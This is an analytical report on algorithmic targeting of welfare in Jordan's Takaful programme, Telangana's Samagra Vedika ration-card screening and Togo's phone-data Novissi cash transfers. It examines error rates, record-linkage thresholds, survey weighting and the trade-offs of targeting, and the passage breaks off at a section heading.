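Because the printed weights are rounded, the last figure could be anywhere from about 4 to 22 per cent. But on these weights, a car of any age counts against a family. A family that would score between 93 and 119 dinars without a car loses its place if it owns a 20-year-old one.

The weights reflect averages across the survey, in which families with old cars presumably did spend more than otherwise similar families without one. Those averages are not a reliable guide to Burbaita, a poor village in the south where people use cars to fetch water and firewood. Mariam, who lives there, told Human Rights Watch that "the car destroyed us". Her family received payments in 2021 and lost them in 2022, though it sometimes cannot afford diesel. She said that officials class the car as a goods vehicle. Such a vehicle has a weight of 0.18, which raises predicted spending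 by about 20 per cent regardless of the vehicle's age. Another villager, who owns a forty-year-old car, did not qualify.

The fund uses a single formula for the whole country, so a car has the same weight in Burbaita as in the capital, Amman. The formula also lowers predictions by about 25 per cent for everyone in the rural parts of Tafilah, Burbaita's governorate. A family there with a 20-year-old car therefore gets roughly the same prediction as an identical family in Amman without one. But it still ranks behind its carless neighbours for assistance, even though they may be no worse off.

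People also change their behaviour in response to the rule. An activist in Burbaita had registered six or seven of his neighbours' cars in his own name so that they could qualify. Janz and Nimeh found that after two years of payments, families just inside the cut-off were about 8 percentage points less likely to own a car than families just outside it. They suggest that some families may avoid buying assets to stay eligible, but they could not test this. The gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant when they used corrected data from later in 2022 as the starting point.

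### Electricity and water

The formula predicts a higher income for families with higher water and electricity bills. If the bill also enters the formula as a logarithm, doubling it raises predicted spending by about 11 per cent.

A poor family may have a high electricity bill because its home leaks heat or its appliances are old. Human Rights Watch cites a 2020 study in Amman in which almost three-quarters of low- and middle-income households lived in poorly insulated flats. According to the government's strategy, less than 4 per cent of the poorest tenth can afford cost-saving equipment such as solar water heaters. Nearly everyone the investigators asked about electricity used 500 to 600 kilowatt-hours a month, compared with a national median of 300.

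That comparison is weaker than it looks, because large families use more electricity and the formula takes household size into account separately. In Janz and Nimeh's data, families in the programme averaged 5.6 members, compared with 3.2 among the other applicants. A fairer test would compare the bills of poor and better-off families of the same size.

Some electricity bills do not reflect the family's own use, because tenants often pay their landlord for electricity and several households may share a meter. The published variable is also the value of the bill rather than the amount consumed, so a price rise makes a family look richer even if it uses no more power. Fuel and electricity prices rose by 32 per cent in the year to January 2023, which would raise predicted spending by about 4 per cent. If everybody's bill rises in proportion, the ranking does not change, but more families rise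 above a cut-off fixed in dinars.

### Businesses

A business with capital of 3,000 dinars (about $4,200) or more disqualifies the family. The fund adds the value of a smaller business to the family's income. It ignores an inactive business if the owner has reported its closure.

Capital indicates income only if the business earns something, and the rule takes no account of debt. A tailor in central Amman received support in 2019 and lost it the next year. His shop had been struggling since 2011, and the pandemic forced him to borrow 12,000 dinars for electricity, rent and other basic needs. In the village of Jurf al-Darawish, a man who had lost his job at a petrol station bought a small shop, which was nearly bare when the investigators visited. The fund rejected him twice in 2021. Human Rights Watch does not say what either shop was worth, so it is unclear whether the 3,000-dinar rule or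 the ranking excluded the two men.

In The Jordan Times article *National Aid Fund continues mission to economically empower vulnerable groups*, the fund's spokesperson lists debt among the "around 57 indicators". However, none of the 44 printed weights is for debt.

### Household size and reported income

The fund deliberately counts only the Jordanian members of a household, a rule that better data would not change. Jordanian women generally cannot pass on their citizenship to a foreign husband or their children with him, so the fund counts most of their families as one person. Hiba has a Syrian husband and three children. Counting the five of them as one person raises their predicted spending per head by about two-thirds through the household-size weights alone, and if the family is selected anyway, it receives the minimum of 40 dinars.

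Taking the higher of the predicted and reported incomes can overstate a family's income even when both figures are right on average. Suppose a family has 100 dinars a head, and each figure is equally likely to be 80 or 120, independently of the other. The higher figure is 120 in three cases out of four, so the score averages 110. The rule identifies people who earn more than their possessions suggest, but it also makes poor families look richer. It determined the score of about one in eight of the households that remained after Janz and Nimeh removed incomplete and ineligible cases, and they recommend ranking by the prediction alone.

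Applicants' reports are also biased. Several applicants told Human Rights Watch that the online form rejects expenses above the family's income, though the fund says it allows a gap of about 20 per cent. The fund introduced the limit because many applicants had declared high expenses and no income. Abdelhameed, who earns 250 dinars a month in a coffee shop and has expenses of about 460, understated his expenses to match his income. Others overstated their income. Ibrahim, a laid-off pharmacist's assistant with a wife and four children, declared 300 dinars of income he did not have. That is 50 dinars per person, well below the cut-off, so it would have affected his rank only if the formula had predicted less.

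### What the interviews can establish

Human Rights Watch conducted 70 interviews between October 2021 and April 2023, 36 of them with individuals or families who had applied to Takaful. It also read World Bank documents, questioned the fund and analysed 395 posts and comments from two Facebook groups, which it says are not statistically representative.

This is good evidence of how the system can go wrong, because even one family that needs its car to fetch water shows that owning a car does not always mean comfort. It does not show how often that happens, because the investigators did not choose families at random or measure what they consumed, and rejected applicants rarely knew the reason. There were also more than three applications for every place, so many poor families would have missed out even if they owned nothing.

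Some of the accounts can be checked against the printed weights, though the formula may have changed in between. A vegetable seller in Amman said the fund had rejected him because he inherited a house. In the printed version, owning property raises predicted spending by less than 2 per cent, and it excludes a family outright only if the family owns two properties or the value is high. The fund said that a household headed by a woman is more likely to qualify than an otherwise identical one headed by a man, but the printed weights, added together, make predicted spending 4 per cent higher for a divorced woman than for a man and 7 per cent higher for a widow, so both are less likely to qualify.

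Nobody appears to have published an exclusion error for the programme. Janz and Nimeh report that 2.5 per cent of families eligible by rank received no payment, while 1.3 per cent of ineligible families received one. These figures show that the fund follows its ranking, but they don't measure how accurately the ranking identifies poor families. The government has said, without giving numbers, that a World Bank simulation found the method "approximates well the poverty level of households".

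### The replies, and changes up to 2026

The fund answered that its indicators measure several dimensions of poverty and that no single one excludes a family, apart from the rules on newer cars and larger businesses. It said that about a quarter of the families it pays own a car. This shows that owning an older car doesn't automatically disqualify a family, but it doesn't show whether the ranking gives the car the right weight.

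The World Bank, which helped finance the programme, told the investigators that Takaful was among Jordan's "most redistributive and cost-effective" programmes against poverty, and that technology was no substitute for contact between institutions and people. In a fact sheet, the World Bank estimates that the programme reduced poverty by 1.4 percentage points in 2021, and describes automation as a safeguard because no official can alter the score. These claims are compatible with the families' accounts, because a programme can get more money to the poor per dinar than fuel subsidies do and still miss most poor families.

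The programme has grown since then. According to The Jordan Times, the fund's two monthly schemes supported 220,000 households in 2023 and 248,912 in 2025, including 198,868 in the Unified Cash Transfer programme. Adding places brings in families just above the old cut-off but does not change the ranking.

It is less clear whether the formula has improved. The World Bank expected to release an evaluation of it in July 2023, and in summer 2024 officials were revising the formula with newer survey data. The World Bank's *Environmental and Social Systems Assessment (ESSA)* of March 2025 still listed the formula as a risk to fair distribution if the government did not refine it accurately and apply it transparently. A new social registry, which the Bank wants to cover 75 per cent of the population, was due by the end of 2025. Ammon News' *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection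 Program* reported in early 2026 that the government had postponed the registry to June. It is not publicly clear whether the registry has opened or a new formula is in use.

### Home visits and appeals

Fund employees visit applicants, in person or by video, to check their data, and the computer then ranks the family again. In 2025 a field survey covered 36,866 households. Visits can reveal that a family said to live in a tent has a flat, or that it sold its car. But Janz and Nimeh note that the fund visits eligible families and often skips those far from eligible. It is therefore better able to find people who should not receive money than people it has wrongly turned away. Visits also introduce the visitor's idea of what poverty looks like. One couple said an interviewer on a video call asked them to point the camera at "something messy".

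Families whom visits miss can appeal, but only if they know that they can. In a 2020 survey by the fund and UNICEF, 75 per cent of applicants were unaware that they could complain about the registration process. The fund still received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022. If all 107 employees on the programme had worked only on appeals, each would have had to handle about 934. The fund reported a 98 per cent response rate, but this does not measure how many decisions it corrected.

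The World Bank says applicants can see their score and the reasons for exclusion, and can ask the fund to correct wrong data. Fatima, a widow in East Amman whose children are not citizens, appealed online and got the same decision without a reason.

Both remedies mainly correct errors in records. If Mariam appeals and an official confirms that she owns an old car, her score stays the same. To help her, the fund would have to change the formula, for example by ignoring cars above a certain age or giving them a lower weight in villages without public transport. This would also admit some better-off car owners. Analysts could use the expenditure survey, which Human Rights Watch has asked the government to publish, to estimate how many.

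### Whether to target at all

Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to abandon the ranking and pay benefits to everyone in broad categories, such as children and old people. Critics of targeting often point to its error rates. Stephen Kidd, who co-wrote the study of Bangladesh, Indonesia, Rwanda and Sri Lanka, has cited rates of 82 and 90 per cent in other schemes.

How badly such figures reflect on the ranking depends on who counts as wrongly excluded. If every poor household without a benefit counts, most of the error can come from the limited budget rather than the ranking. Human Rights Watch's *Jordan Should Take Social Protection All the Way* (2023) compares the programme's 120,000 places in 2022 with some 580,000 poor households. Even a perfect ranking would have left out 79 per cent of them, so a rate of 82 per cent would have been close to the best possible. (The minimum is lower if the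 580,000 include non-citizens, who could not apply.) If the target group is only as large as the programme, as in Kidd and Wylde's simulations, rates of 82 or 90 per cent would be very bad.

The economists Rema Hanna and Benjamin Olken defend targeting by arguing that spreading a fixed budget over everyone gives the poorest less. In 2025 the Jordanian programme paid 18.3 million dinars a month to about 1.01 million people, or 18 dinars each. Divided among the whole population, which the fund's percentages imply is 8.6 million, the same money would come to about 2 dinars each. Recipients are 12 per cent of the population, so the poor as a group receive more than they would from a universal payment as long as the targeted programme reaches more than 12 per cent of them, which any method better than a lottery would achieve.

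This argument holds for the poor as a group, but a poor family that the formula leaves out gets nothing instead of 2 dinars a head. It also assumes a fixed budget, which the critics dispute. The International Labour Organization argues that governments can raise revenue or move spending to pay for universal benefits, and supporters often expect voters to fund a programme more generously if they benefit from it themselves. Another drawback of targeting is that people may distrust the selection, as fourteen interviewees did. Nine of them suspected nepotism or corruption, which Human Rights Watch could not verify. Error rates cannot be used to predict whether Jordan would spend more on a universal scheme, because that depends on politics.

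Benefits by category are a middle course between ranking families and paying everyone. An official can check a child's age from a birth certificate, without asking about cars or electricity bills, and the government could begin with the youngest children and raise the age limit later. Development Pathways, a consultancy critical of targeting, estimates that modest universal child, disability and old-age benefits would cost 280 million dinars in the first year, compared with the National Aid Fund's entire cash budget of 240 million in 2023. The cost would rise from less than 1 per cent of national income to slightly above 2 per cent by 2035. Some of the money would go to rich families, while poor working-age adults without children or a disability would get nothing.

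The government is adding a small programme of this kind while keeping the ranking. The World Bank's *Resilient and Sustainable Social Protection Program (RSSP)* (2025) sets a target of dedicated payments to 20,000 elderly and disabled people, alongside cash transfers to 1.2 million people.

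## Telangana, India: cancelling food subsidy cards from linked government records

Officials in the Indian state of Telangana have refused subsidised food to poor families over cars that belonged to strangers. The state screens holders of food security cards (ration cards) with Samagra Vedika, a system that combines up to 30 government databases into a profile of each resident. The system searches the profile for anything that disqualifies the family, rather than estimating income from a survey. Its accuracy therefore depends on whether each record is correct and whether the software has matched it to the right person.

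With her food subsidy card, Bismillah Bee, a widow who peels garlic for a living in a Hyderabad slum, used to get up to 12 kilograms of rice at 1 rupee a kilogram, when the market price was about 40 rupees. To qualify for a card, a family must earn less than 150,000 rupees a year (about $1,800) in the countryside or 200,000 in a town. It must also have no car or other four-wheeler, no regular job and no business such as a shop.

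Officials used to check these conditions through visits and documents. The Hyderabad police began using Samagra Vedika in 2016 to profile people of interest, and the state tried it on food cards the same year. By 2018 it covered most state welfare schemes, according to Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation by Al Jazeera and the Indian newsroom The Reporters' Collective. Officials still made the final decision, but they had to consult the system first and give reasons and evidence if they went against it.

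### How the software links records

Samagra Vedika links records mainly by name and address and does not need a shared identity number. Clerks spell names and addresses in many ways across several languages, so a search for exact matches would miss many records of the same person. The state therefore bought record linkage software from a private company, Posidex Technologies. The software's details are secret, but Amnesty International (2024) describes how such software generally works.

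1. Clean the records and sort them into blocks that could plausibly match, for example by district. Telangana had more than 380 million records, and comparing each with every other would take about 72 quadrillion comparisons.
2. Compare the two records in each remaining pair, field by field, and combine the results into a similarity score. Telangana's fields appear to be name, address, date of birth, phone number and father's name.
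3. Treat the pair as one person if the score is above a threshold.
4. Group all the matching records into a single profile.

In an invented example, Ramesh Kumar pulls a rickshaw and lives at House 14, Tank Road, Warangal. The vehicle register lists a car owned by Ramesh Kumar Rao of House 41, Tank Road, Warangal. A simple way to score similarity is to double the number of shared words and divide by the total number of words in both entries. The names score 2 × 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.8, the addresses score 2 × 4 / (5 + 5) = 0.8, and the average is 0.8. With a match threshold of 0.75, the software treats the two men as one person and wrongly records the rickshaw puller's household as owning a car.

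Raising the threshold to 0.85 would keep them apart, but it would also miss some real owners. Suppose Anil Reddy holds a food card and has registered his car as Anil Prasad Reddy, and a clerk has mistyped his house number. His two records also score 0.8, so no threshold can separate the true match from the false one. Comparing the father's name as well could separate them, if both registers contained it. That field would score 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second, changing the averages to 0.53 and 0.87. But Amnesty International found that only name and address appear in all the databases.

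Something similar happened to Bismillah Bee. The software wrongly matched her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, to a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali.

### Choosing a threshold

The table below shows the trade-off for 10,000 imaginary families with food cards, of whom 500 own a car.

| Threshold | Owners found | Owners missed | Non-owners wrongly tagged | Share of tags that are wrong | Families classified correctly |
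|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 300 | 200 | 20 | 6% | 98% |
| 0.85 | 450 | 50 | 350 | 44% | 96% |
| 0.75 | 490 | 10 | 1,900 | 79% | 81% |

Among families tagged as car owners, wrong tags can outnumber right ones because far more families have no car than have one. If 9,500 families have no car, even a small error rate means hundreds of them are wrongly tagged as owners.

The best threshold depends on how much weight each kind of mistake gets. The middle row is best if missing an owner counts ten times as much as wrongly tagging a poor family, and the top row is best if those weights are reversed. A government that counts only its own money would choose the bottom row, because wrongly cancelling a card saves it a subsidy. Amnesty International argues that a state that has to justify the price of such software has an incentive to favour such a threshold. Telangana has not disclosed its threshold,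 so this incentive is a reason for suspicion but doesn't show what the state chose.

False merges tend to make a poor family look richer than it is, because a stranger's record can add a car, a house or a government job to the family's profile but can't remove what the family doesn't have. This measurement bias grows with family size. If each person has a 0.5 per cent chance of acquiring a stranger's asset, a household of two has about a 1 per cent chance and a household of ten about 5 per cent. The risk is presumably higher for people with common names in crowded neighbourhoods, where many addresses look alike.

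Amnesty International planned to test whether the software excluded some groups more than others by running fabricated personal records through EntityMatch, the Posidex product on which Samagra Vedika is based, and studying which ones it merged. It gave up after a year because access cost too much. The test would have shown which kinds of names the product confuses, but not how often Telangana's own version did so, since the state may use different settings.

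### The cancelled cards

Between 2014 and 2019 the state cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards and rejected 142,086 new applications. The Caravan's *Cancelled ration cards deprived Telangana's poor of food rations amid lockdown* (2020) cites an affidavit in which the state put total cancellations at 1,861,171, including 1.171 million in 2014, 521,000 in 2016 and 40,684 in 2019. Samagra Vedika did not exist in 2014, so it could have been involved in at most about 690,000 cancellations, or 37 per cent.

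Even that is an upper limit, because the state applied seventeen tests. Some depended on Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number, and some on local officials who certified that a person had died or moved away. The state also cancelled cards that nobody seemed to be using. It withdrew Fatima Begum's card in 2016 because her family had drawn no rations for six months, which it took as proof that she wanted the card for something else. Her son told The Caravan that the family had tried, but the shop's machine did not recognise their fingerprints. The state replied that every shop had an iris scanner as a backup, but the son said theirs did not. If the family is right, the record of no purchases was accurate, but the state drew the wrong conclusion from it.

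Records can also be wrong before anybody links them. The Reporters' Collective found such errors in Haryana, a northern state with a similar system called Family ID. Its database listed living pensioners as dead and recorded an income of 600,000 rupees a year for a nine-year-old girl. A 102-year-old man whose pension had stopped staged a wedding procession to prove he was alive. The state's chief minister admitted that 44,050 (70 per cent) of 63,353 pensioners whom officials had removed using Family ID were eligible. A better matching threshold would not have helped most of these people if the fault lay in the records.

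### What the recheck measured

S. Q. Masood, an activist with the Hyderabad charity ASEEM, challenged the cancellations in court in 2020. The state's High Court eventually dismissed the case because the pandemic lockdown had ended. The Supreme Court disagreed, and on 27 April 2022 it ordered the state to conduct "a field verification of all the ration cards" it had cancelled under central government directives of 2016 (*S Q Masood versus State of Telangana & Ors*, 2022). The judges also asked what checks, if any, officials had made before cancelling. They told the state's lawyers at the hearing that the case was "not a luxury litigation" (Chowdhury, 2022, *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification*).

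Households had to apply for the recheck, and 491,899 did. By July 2022 officials had processed 205,734 applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5 per cent. The Pulitzer Center investigation, which reported these figures, concludes that the state had wrongly cancelled at least 7.5 per cent of the cards. At best, that rate holds only for the applications processed by then. The same rate would give about 37,000 wrongly cancelled cards across all the applications, and about 140,000 across all 1.86 million cancellations.

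Neither extrapolation is reliable. About three-quarters of the households that lost a card did not apply. Some presumably knew they were ineligible, which would lower the rate among non-applicants. Others may have moved, obtained a new card or never heard of the recheck. As far as anyone has reported, officials also did not pick the first 205,734 applications at random.

The approvals are an imperfect measure of past mistakes. A family that was too well off in 2016 may have become poor by 2022, or the reverse. Officials may also have wrongly refused an eligible family a second time, which would make the original cancellation count as correct. They accepted Bismillah Bee's proof that the car belonged to someone else, but then rejected her because her family's income was supposedly too high, which the journalists found to be untrue.

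The recheck pooled cards the state had cancelled for different reasons, so 7.5 per cent is not the error rate of Samagra Vedika. To measure the system's errors, officials could draw a random sample of the cards it flagged and send visitors who do not know why each family lost its card. If the true error rate were 7.5 per cent, an estimate from 2,000 visits would usually be within about 1.2 percentage points of it.

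According to a December 2023 newspaper report cited by the fact-checker Parasa (2024), officials had restored about 983 cards after verification. This later figure is lower but even harder to interpret, because it is unclear whether it covers the whole state or only the district of Medchal, which had lost 95,040 cards in 2016.

### The state's case

The state argues that people with money were taking food meant for the poor. G. T. Venkateshwar Rao, an official responsible for electronic services, said that owners of cars, businesses and large amounts of land were claiming subsidised grain and old-age pensions while eligible people went without (HuffPost India's *Telangana Offered Its Own 360 Degree Citizen Tracking System To Modi Govt* (2020)). Jayesh Ranjan, who headed the state's information technology department, argued that in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and led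 to corruption. Posidex advertises savings of a few billion rupees a year for a state government.

The recheck gives this argument some support, since officials turned down 92.5 per cent of the applications they processed. But cancelling cards addresses only part of the problem, because shop dealers also divert subsidised grain. Maher Bee's application was rejected in 2021 over a car that she and her husband did not own. Her husband cannot drive because polio paralysed his left leg. She told the journalists that she now buys the same rice from dealers who divert it, at more than three times the subsidised price.

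Officials have given several figures for the system's accuracy, but no published data supports them. In 2019 Ranjan said the system could assemble a person's records from a name "at about 96% accuracy". That figure is not enough to judge the cancellations. In the middle row of the table above, accuracy is also 96 per cent, but 44 per cent of the families tagged as car owners have no car.

The government has also said that it links a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5 per cent of cases, and that it has corrected most of these errors. Fewer than one tag in twenty is wrong if "cases" means tagged families, but up to half of the tags could be wrong if it means all the families checked. The journalists contrast this 5 per cent with the 7.5 per cent from the recheck, but the comparison is of little use because the two figures have different denominators.

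In January 2024 Ranjan told South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) that the system filtered out up to 95 per cent of spurious applications, up from 84 per cent. That figure measures only how many ineligible people the system catches. In the table, the lowest threshold catches 98 per cent of car owners but also produces the most false accusations. Ranjan added that Al Jazeera had found a single case of wrongful exclusion. Al Jazeera had in fact confirmed three by visiting the families, out of about ten listed in the Supreme Court petition.

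### Why the errors stayed hidden

The state sent no notices before it cancelled cards. An official in the food department told The Caravan that the law required notices, but that with so many cards "it is not practical to follow this process". Families found out when a shop turned them away. The department then verified the cases of those who complained, so it learned only about mistakes that somebody had the time and knowledge to contest. It had also described all the cancelled cards as fraudulent, so wrongful cancellations added to the reported savings.

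A family that complained had to prove that it did not own something. Bismillah Bee lost her card in 2016, and officials took until 2021 to reject her application for a new one. With ASEEM's help, she then found the registration number of the car she supposedly owned and traced its owner. A visit from an official would have been far easier, but she said nobody came. Officials had little reason to take her side, because they needed evidence only if they overruled the software. Some told The Reporters' Collective that they trusted the software because people lie about their wealth.

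Court rulings were slow to help. In May 2020 the High Court ordered the state to reissue cards it had cancelled without notice, but two families named in the case were still waiting in August. In November 2023 the same court found Maher Bee eligible for a card, but only when the state next issued new ones.

### The system in 2025 and 2026

The government that took office in December 2023 kept Samagra Vedika to screen new applications. By July 2025 it had begun issuing more than 560,000 new cards, which brought the total to 9.56 million households, according to South First's *No bribes, no brokers* (2025). Deccan Chronicle reports that officials scrutinised applications ward by ward and that the department ordered detailed field surveys. It is unclear whether officials also used Samagra Vedika in this round, or how many of the new cards went to families whose old cards had been wrongly cancelled.

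By July 2026 there were 10.5 million cards, and holders had to pass an electronic identity check to keep receiving rations (Deccan Chronicle's *Ration Card e-KYC Mandatory by July 31; No Deadline Extension Yet*). The same month, a national parliamentary committee reported that fingerprint and similar checks often fail for elderly people and manual labourers. Its suspect cases also included 22 million ration cards across India that were inactive, as Fatima Begum's would have appeared to be, and it recommended verifying them by a deadline (PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*).

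Telangana's chief minister, Revanth Reddy, wants a larger system. In May 2026 he ordered a "unified card" for every citizen, with AI-based profiles that track all the benefits a person receives (News On AIR's *Telangana CM orders officials to create "one stop multi purpose Unified Card"* (2026)). The system would also send death certificates straight to the pensions database so that officials can remove the names of people who have died. The order also calls for eliminating "human interface" in welfare delivery, according to South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop 'illegal' unified card plan* (2026). In July 2026 ASEEM and the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, asked Reddy to shelve the plan and to suspend Samagra Vedika until a law governs it. They also asked the state to audit the system, have a person review every case before refusing a benefit, and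 carry out the field verification that the Supreme Court had ordered four years earlier.

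## Togo: choosing cash recipients from mobile phone records

When Covid-19 arrived, the government of Togo had no register of poor households and no linked databases like Telangana's, so in late 2020 it chose rural cash recipients based on how they used their mobile phones. A machine-learning model ranked phone subscribers from poorest to richest and identified more poor people than the other methods available at the time. But it could rank only people whose SIM cards appeared in the phone companies' records, and many poor people were excluded before the ranking.

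The programme, Novissi, had started in April 2020 as relief for informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé, where the lockdown had stopped many people from working. Applicants dialled in from any phone, the government checked their occupation in the voter register, and about 510,000 people received payments by mobile money. Selecting people by occupation suited an emergency in the capital, but it is a bad way to find the poorest people nationwide. Aiken and colleagues calculate that a national programme using this method would miss 76 per cent of them, compared with 71 per cent for a lottery.

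In the countryside, the government worked with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. They had enough money to pay 29 per cent of the people who registered in the chosen areas. *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021) counts 49,083 eligible registrations between November 2020 and August 2021. Each recipient got five monthly payments, and researchers measured the effects in a separate randomised trial.

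### From call records to a ranking

The government limited the programme to the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative units. It chose them using each canton's average wealth, as estimated by an existing map derived from satellite images. These averages had a correlation of 0.57 with consumption in a household survey, so the programme probably left out some cantons that were among the 100 poorest.

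Aiken and colleagues ranked individual subscribers within the 100 cantons. Togo's two phone companies gave them records for 5.83 million numbers from March to September 2020. The records showed who called or texted whom, when and through which tower, along with data use and mobile money transfers. For each number, the researchers calculated around a thousand features, such as the share of calls made at night.

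In September 2020, interviewers telephoned a sample of subscribers and asked about their households. The 8,915 usable interviews became the training data. The researchers fitted a gradient boosting model, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They used the model to score every subscriber on the network and gave the government a list of the qualifying SIM cards, without the scores or the call records.

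The predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the label, so they account for about 17 per cent of its variation. Much of this comes from geography. Most of the features the model used most often were the number or share of calls a person made from a particular prefecture (Togo has 40 of these districts). A version of the model that used only location features reached a correlation of 0.35, so data on people's other phone habits improved the predictions only modestly.

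### More accurate than the feasible alternatives

To test the method, the researchers scored each survey respondent with a model trained without that respondent's answers. They compared the lowest-scoring 29 per cent with the 29 per cent who were truly poorest. The table gives each method's exclusion error. The first column uses the phone survey for the 100 poorest cantons. The other two use an in-person survey from 2018 and 2019, one for the whole country and one for rural households.

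| Method | 100 poorest cantons | Whole country | All rural areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% | 57% |
| Poorest prefectures first | 61% | 55% | 63% |
| Poorest cantons first | 67% | 52% | 64% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts first | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% | 63% |
| Informal workers first (the rule in Lomé) | 78% | 76% | 79% |
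| Lottery | 70% | 71% | 71% |
| Full proxy means test (not feasible in 2020) | no data | 37% | 46% |

In the 100 cantons, the phone method missed 53 per cent of the poorest, while the feasible alternatives missed 59 to 78 per cent. The researchers themselves proposed the best alternative, paying farm workers first, which the government had not considered. Selecting people by their spending on calls and texts, the most obvious sign of wealth in a phone record, did barely better than a lottery.

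The phone method did worse than a full proxy means test, which missed only 37 per cent in the national simulation. Togo could not have used such a test, because it had no registry of households' possessions and no time to build one during the pandemic. The comparison therefore shows how much a registry would have helped. It probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers fitted and tested the formula on the same survey, whereas governments often use formulas that are several years old.

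### A formula stood in for poverty

The first column has a weakness that the others lack, because the researchers trained the model to predict a proxy means test score rather than consumption, then used the same score as "true" poverty in the test. The score comes from a 12-variable formula that they fitted to the 2018–2019 survey, where it explained about 48 per cent of the variation in consumption.

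The table shows that in rural areas, selecting people by the formula itself would have missed 46 per cent of the households with the lowest consumption. The rural test therefore counts some people as correct selections who were not among the poorest by consumption, and it counts some correct decisions as mistakes.

The formula also contains a weight for each prefecture, and the phone model's inputs included where people made their calls. The model could therefore reproduce part of the label without any information about how a person lived. The researchers point out that targeting the poorest prefectures has the same advantage.

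*Targeting Social Protection Programs with Machine Learning and Digital Data* (Aiken 2024), the lead author's dissertation, includes tables that help to judge how much this matters. When the national simulation treats the formula rather than consumption as the truth, exclusion error falls from 50 to 46 per cent for the phone method, from 55 to 49 per cent for targeting by prefecture, and from 52 to 45 per cent for targeting by canton. Using the formula lowers the measured error of all three methods, and slightly more for the geographic ones, so it is unlikely to explain why the phone method did better than they did.

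The last column of the table, which uses consumption, supports this. There the phone method misses 57 per cent of the poorest, while the two geographic methods miss 63 and 64 per cent. This lead of 6 or 7 percentage points is smaller than the 8 to 14 points in the 100 cantons, but it doesn't depend on a formula. However, the column covers richer rural areas as well as the ones Novissi served.

### People lost before the ranking

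These error rates cover only people with phones. Novissi paid by mobile money, so people without access to a phone could not receive it under any selection method. In the 2018–2019 survey, 71 per cent of rural men and 33 per cent of rural women owned a phone. Ownership had probably risen by late 2020, and several people could register on one phone if each had a SIM card and a voter card. The gap in ownership between men and women therefore overstates the gap in access, by an unknown amount.

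The model could score only numbers that had made a call or sent a text between March and September 2020, so having a SIM card did not guarantee a score. Of the registrations in November and December, 27 per cent matched no such record. Ordinary turnover of SIM cards would explain only 3 to 5 per cent. Aiken and colleagues suspect that people bought new SIM cards in order to register, or that families with one main card registered other members on spare ones. If so, the rule affected families that shared a phone the most.

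Many people also never applied. The researchers estimate that about 40 per cent of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register. Applicants answered the form's five questions on the phone's keypad, so they had to be able to read. Only 72 per cent of those who tried eventually succeeded, and a registration took four attempts on average.

Multiplying these shares would not give a reliable total, because the same people may face several of the obstacles. The researchers therefore followed the phone survey's respondents in eligible cantons through each step. The table shows the results for the poorest 29 per cent of them.

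| Outcome | Per 100 of the poorest phone users |
|---|---|
| Had no voter card | fewer than 1 |
| Never tried to register | 39 |
| Tried but did not succeed | 13 |
| Registered, but the model ranked them as too well-off | 19 |
| Selected | 29 |

So 71 of every 100 poor phone users missed out, 19 of them because of the model. A better algorithm could have helped at most those 19. Radio advertising, simpler registration or help from a village volunteer might have reached some of the other 52.

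The model identified 61 per cent of the poor among people who registered, compared with 47 per cent of the poor among phone users in general. Perhaps the poor people who registered also tended to have phone habits that the model links to poverty. Aiken and colleagues also consider the more worrying possibility that the model works best for people who hear about such a programme and manage to sign up.

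The table leaves out people without phones and people whose SIM cards had been idle, because the interviewers could not have called them. The loss among all poor adults was therefore probably higher than 71 per cent.

A programme can avoid some of this loss if it treats not having a phone as a sign of poverty. Aiken tested this with data from an Afghan programme for the very poorest. Among those households, 72 per cent had a phone, compared with 88 per cent of other households. In the simulation, selection from phone records remained accurate when all households without phones were counted as very poor, but was fairly inaccurate when they were ineligible. In Togo, the programme would have needed another way to register and pay people without phones.

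### Who answered the survey

The training data also had a sampling gap. There was no list of phone users in the 100 cantons, so the researchers used each number's calls to estimate how likely its owner was to live there, and kept the 240,000 most likely numbers. They drew 40,000 of these at random, giving some groups a higher chance of selection. Interviewers called 30,244 of the numbers and completed 10,701 interviews, or 35 per cent.

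The researchers then discarded 1,180 interviews by interviewers whose work looked unreliable, for example because the canton, age or sex they recorded often disagreed with Novissi's registry. They dropped another 606 with missing data, which left the 8,915. Even among these respondents, only 68 per cent said they lived in an eligible canton.

People who used their phones little were the hardest to reach. The response rate was 23 per cent among the quarter of subscribers who spent least on calls and texts, and 43 per cent among the quarter who spent most. People who had registered for an earlier round of Novissi also responded more often than others (38 per cent compared with 26 per cent).

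To correct for this, the researchers gave each respondent a weight:

weight = 1 / (chance of being drawn × predicted chance of responding)

The researchers knew each person's chance of being selected for the survey because they had set it. To estimate the chance that a person would complete a usable interview, they trained another model on all 30,244 numbers, using phone records and earlier registrations as predictors.

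Suppose interviewers call 1,000 light phone users and 1,000 heavy ones, and every subscriber has a one in ten chance of being drawn. At the response rates above, about 230 light users and 430 heavy users answer. Each light user who answers gets a weight of 1 / (0.1 × 0.23), or about 43, and each heavy user who answers gets a weight of about 23. Each group then represents the 10,000 subscribers it was drawn from.

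This reweighting, like any other, is accurate only if the light users who answer the survey resemble those who don't. In a hypothetical example, light users who answer consume $1.20 a day on average, and those who don't answer consume $1.00, perhaps because they work in fields without reception. The true average for light users is then about $1.05, but the weighted survey estimate is still $1.20. The response model cannot account for the difference because it uses only phone records and registrations.

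Weights also cannot represent people who had no chance of being drawn, such as those without a phone. In the 2018–2019 survey, households that gave interviewers a phone number consumed $2.56 per person a day, and those that gave none consumed $1.75. (Some of the second group may have had a phone and declined to share the number.)

Women may be under-represented even among phone users. They made up 23 per cent of the phone survey's respondents. If there are as many rural men as women, the ownership rates of 71 per cent for men and 33 per cent for women would make women about 32 per cent of rural phone owners. The comparison is rough because the two surveys cover different areas and years, but it suggests that in some households a man answered for a phone that a woman also used.

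### What the fairness audit covered

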